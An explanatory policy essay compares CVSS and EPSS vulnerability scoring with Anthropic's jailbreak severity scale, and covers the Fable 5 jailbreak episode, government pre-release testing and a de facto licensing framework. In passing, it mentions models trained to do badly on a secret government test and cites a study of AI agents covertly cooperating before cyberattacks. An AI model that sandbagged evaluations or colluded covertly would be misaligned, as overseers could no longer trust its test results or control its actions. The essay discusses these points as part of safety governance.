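A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely attackers are to use it, and the most common mistake people make with the score is to treat it as a measure of risk. Attackers are known to have used only a small share of all published flaws, so an organisation that repairs everything above 9 first will spend much of its time on flaws that no attacker has used. Security teams therefore often add a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days.

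Developers could make the same mistake with jailbreak scores. Suppose each CJS level is five times as serious as the one below, so that levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 1, 5 and 25 units of harm. A developer has a level 3 jailbreak with a 1% chance of being used this month and a level 2 jailbreak with a 50% chance. The expected harm is 0.25 units from the first and 2.5 from the second, so the lower-graded one is ten times as urgent. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability partly measure likelihood, but neither measures whether anybody wants to use the jailbreak. The best evidence of that is in developers' logs, which they would have to pool to produce a forecast like EPSS.

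A CVSS base score stays the same as time passes, while a level on Anthropic's CJS scale can change. Log4Shell scored the maximum of 10 in 2021 and still does. Each approach suits its purpose. A CVSS score measures how severe a vulnerability is for a server's owner, and it remains just as severe until it is patched. A CJS level measures what a language model adds to an attacker's existing tools, so somebody has to keep regrading jailbreaks as those tools change. This work is easy to neglect. CVSS has always had optional adjustments for the current threat, but most people use the base score without them.

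Self-grading is the weakest part of the comparison. Software companies score their own flaws too, but the facts behind a score usually become public, and for most of CVSS's history NIST's National Vulnerability Database has published its own scores, so customers could see where a vendor had scored its flaws too low. The evidence for a jailbreak's grade is a set of prompts and harmful answers that nobody should publish. Capability gain is also much harder to score than anything in CVSS, because it requires specialists and tests on several other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the Fable 5 jailbreak "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", and outsiders have little basis for a firmer claim.

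Anthropic's rule that a level may go up but not down protects against a manager who wants to soften a finished grade, but not against a grader who starts too low. In June, the company would have used its own tests to score a jailbreak of its own model on the most important axis, while its two best models were off the market. An outside grader would have made the result much more convincing, and the Commerce Department's testers were available because they were already examining the safeguards.

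A grade also doesn't determine what to do about a jailbreak. Some security teams have moved from scores to decision trees for this reason. The best-known one, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, came out of Carnegie Mellon University. Its users answer a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, and their answers lead to an instruction. For jailbreaks, the instructions might range from "wait for the next update" through "divert all security questions to a weaker model" to "withdraw the model". A decision tree like this would have been more useful in June than a score, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about the response as well as the severity.

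### What the government asks for before release

Ten days before the order on Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the executive order tells the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework through which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is covered. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that the framework is to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

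The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and Congress has passed no new one. However, export controls already existed, and the government needed only a few days to use them against Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a list of approved customers. After both episodes, developers may find it hard to treat a government request as optional, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

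Four days after the order, the Brennan Center (2026) wrote that the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The rules have not become much clearer since. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its framework in August but chose not to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

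Keeping the classified test's questions secret is easy to defend. Developers who saw them could train their models to do badly on the test, and a list of what worries the government most would interest attackers. But the government could still publish what happens to a model that fails, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Without that information, a developer that learns of a jailbreak can't tell whether reporting it will lead to a week of joint repairs or the loss of its best product, so some developers will be tempted to look less hard for jailbreaks.

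Anthropic responded to the episode by promising government testers more access. They would be able to use its most capable models and their safeguards before release, work alongside its engineers, and see its reports on misuse in advance. Anthropic also promised computing power for government research. Testers who already know a model and its safeguards should need less time to judge the next report like Amazon's. That time saving is probably the most practical improvement to result.

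RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and give Chinese competitors an advantage. In the jailbreak case, one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's results was Chinese, so an American order could not withdraw it.

Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all leading developers. The severity scale would give such a law terms for describing how serious a jailbreak is, but the law would still have to specify who grades jailbreaks, how quickly they must do it, and what level justifies withdrawing a model.
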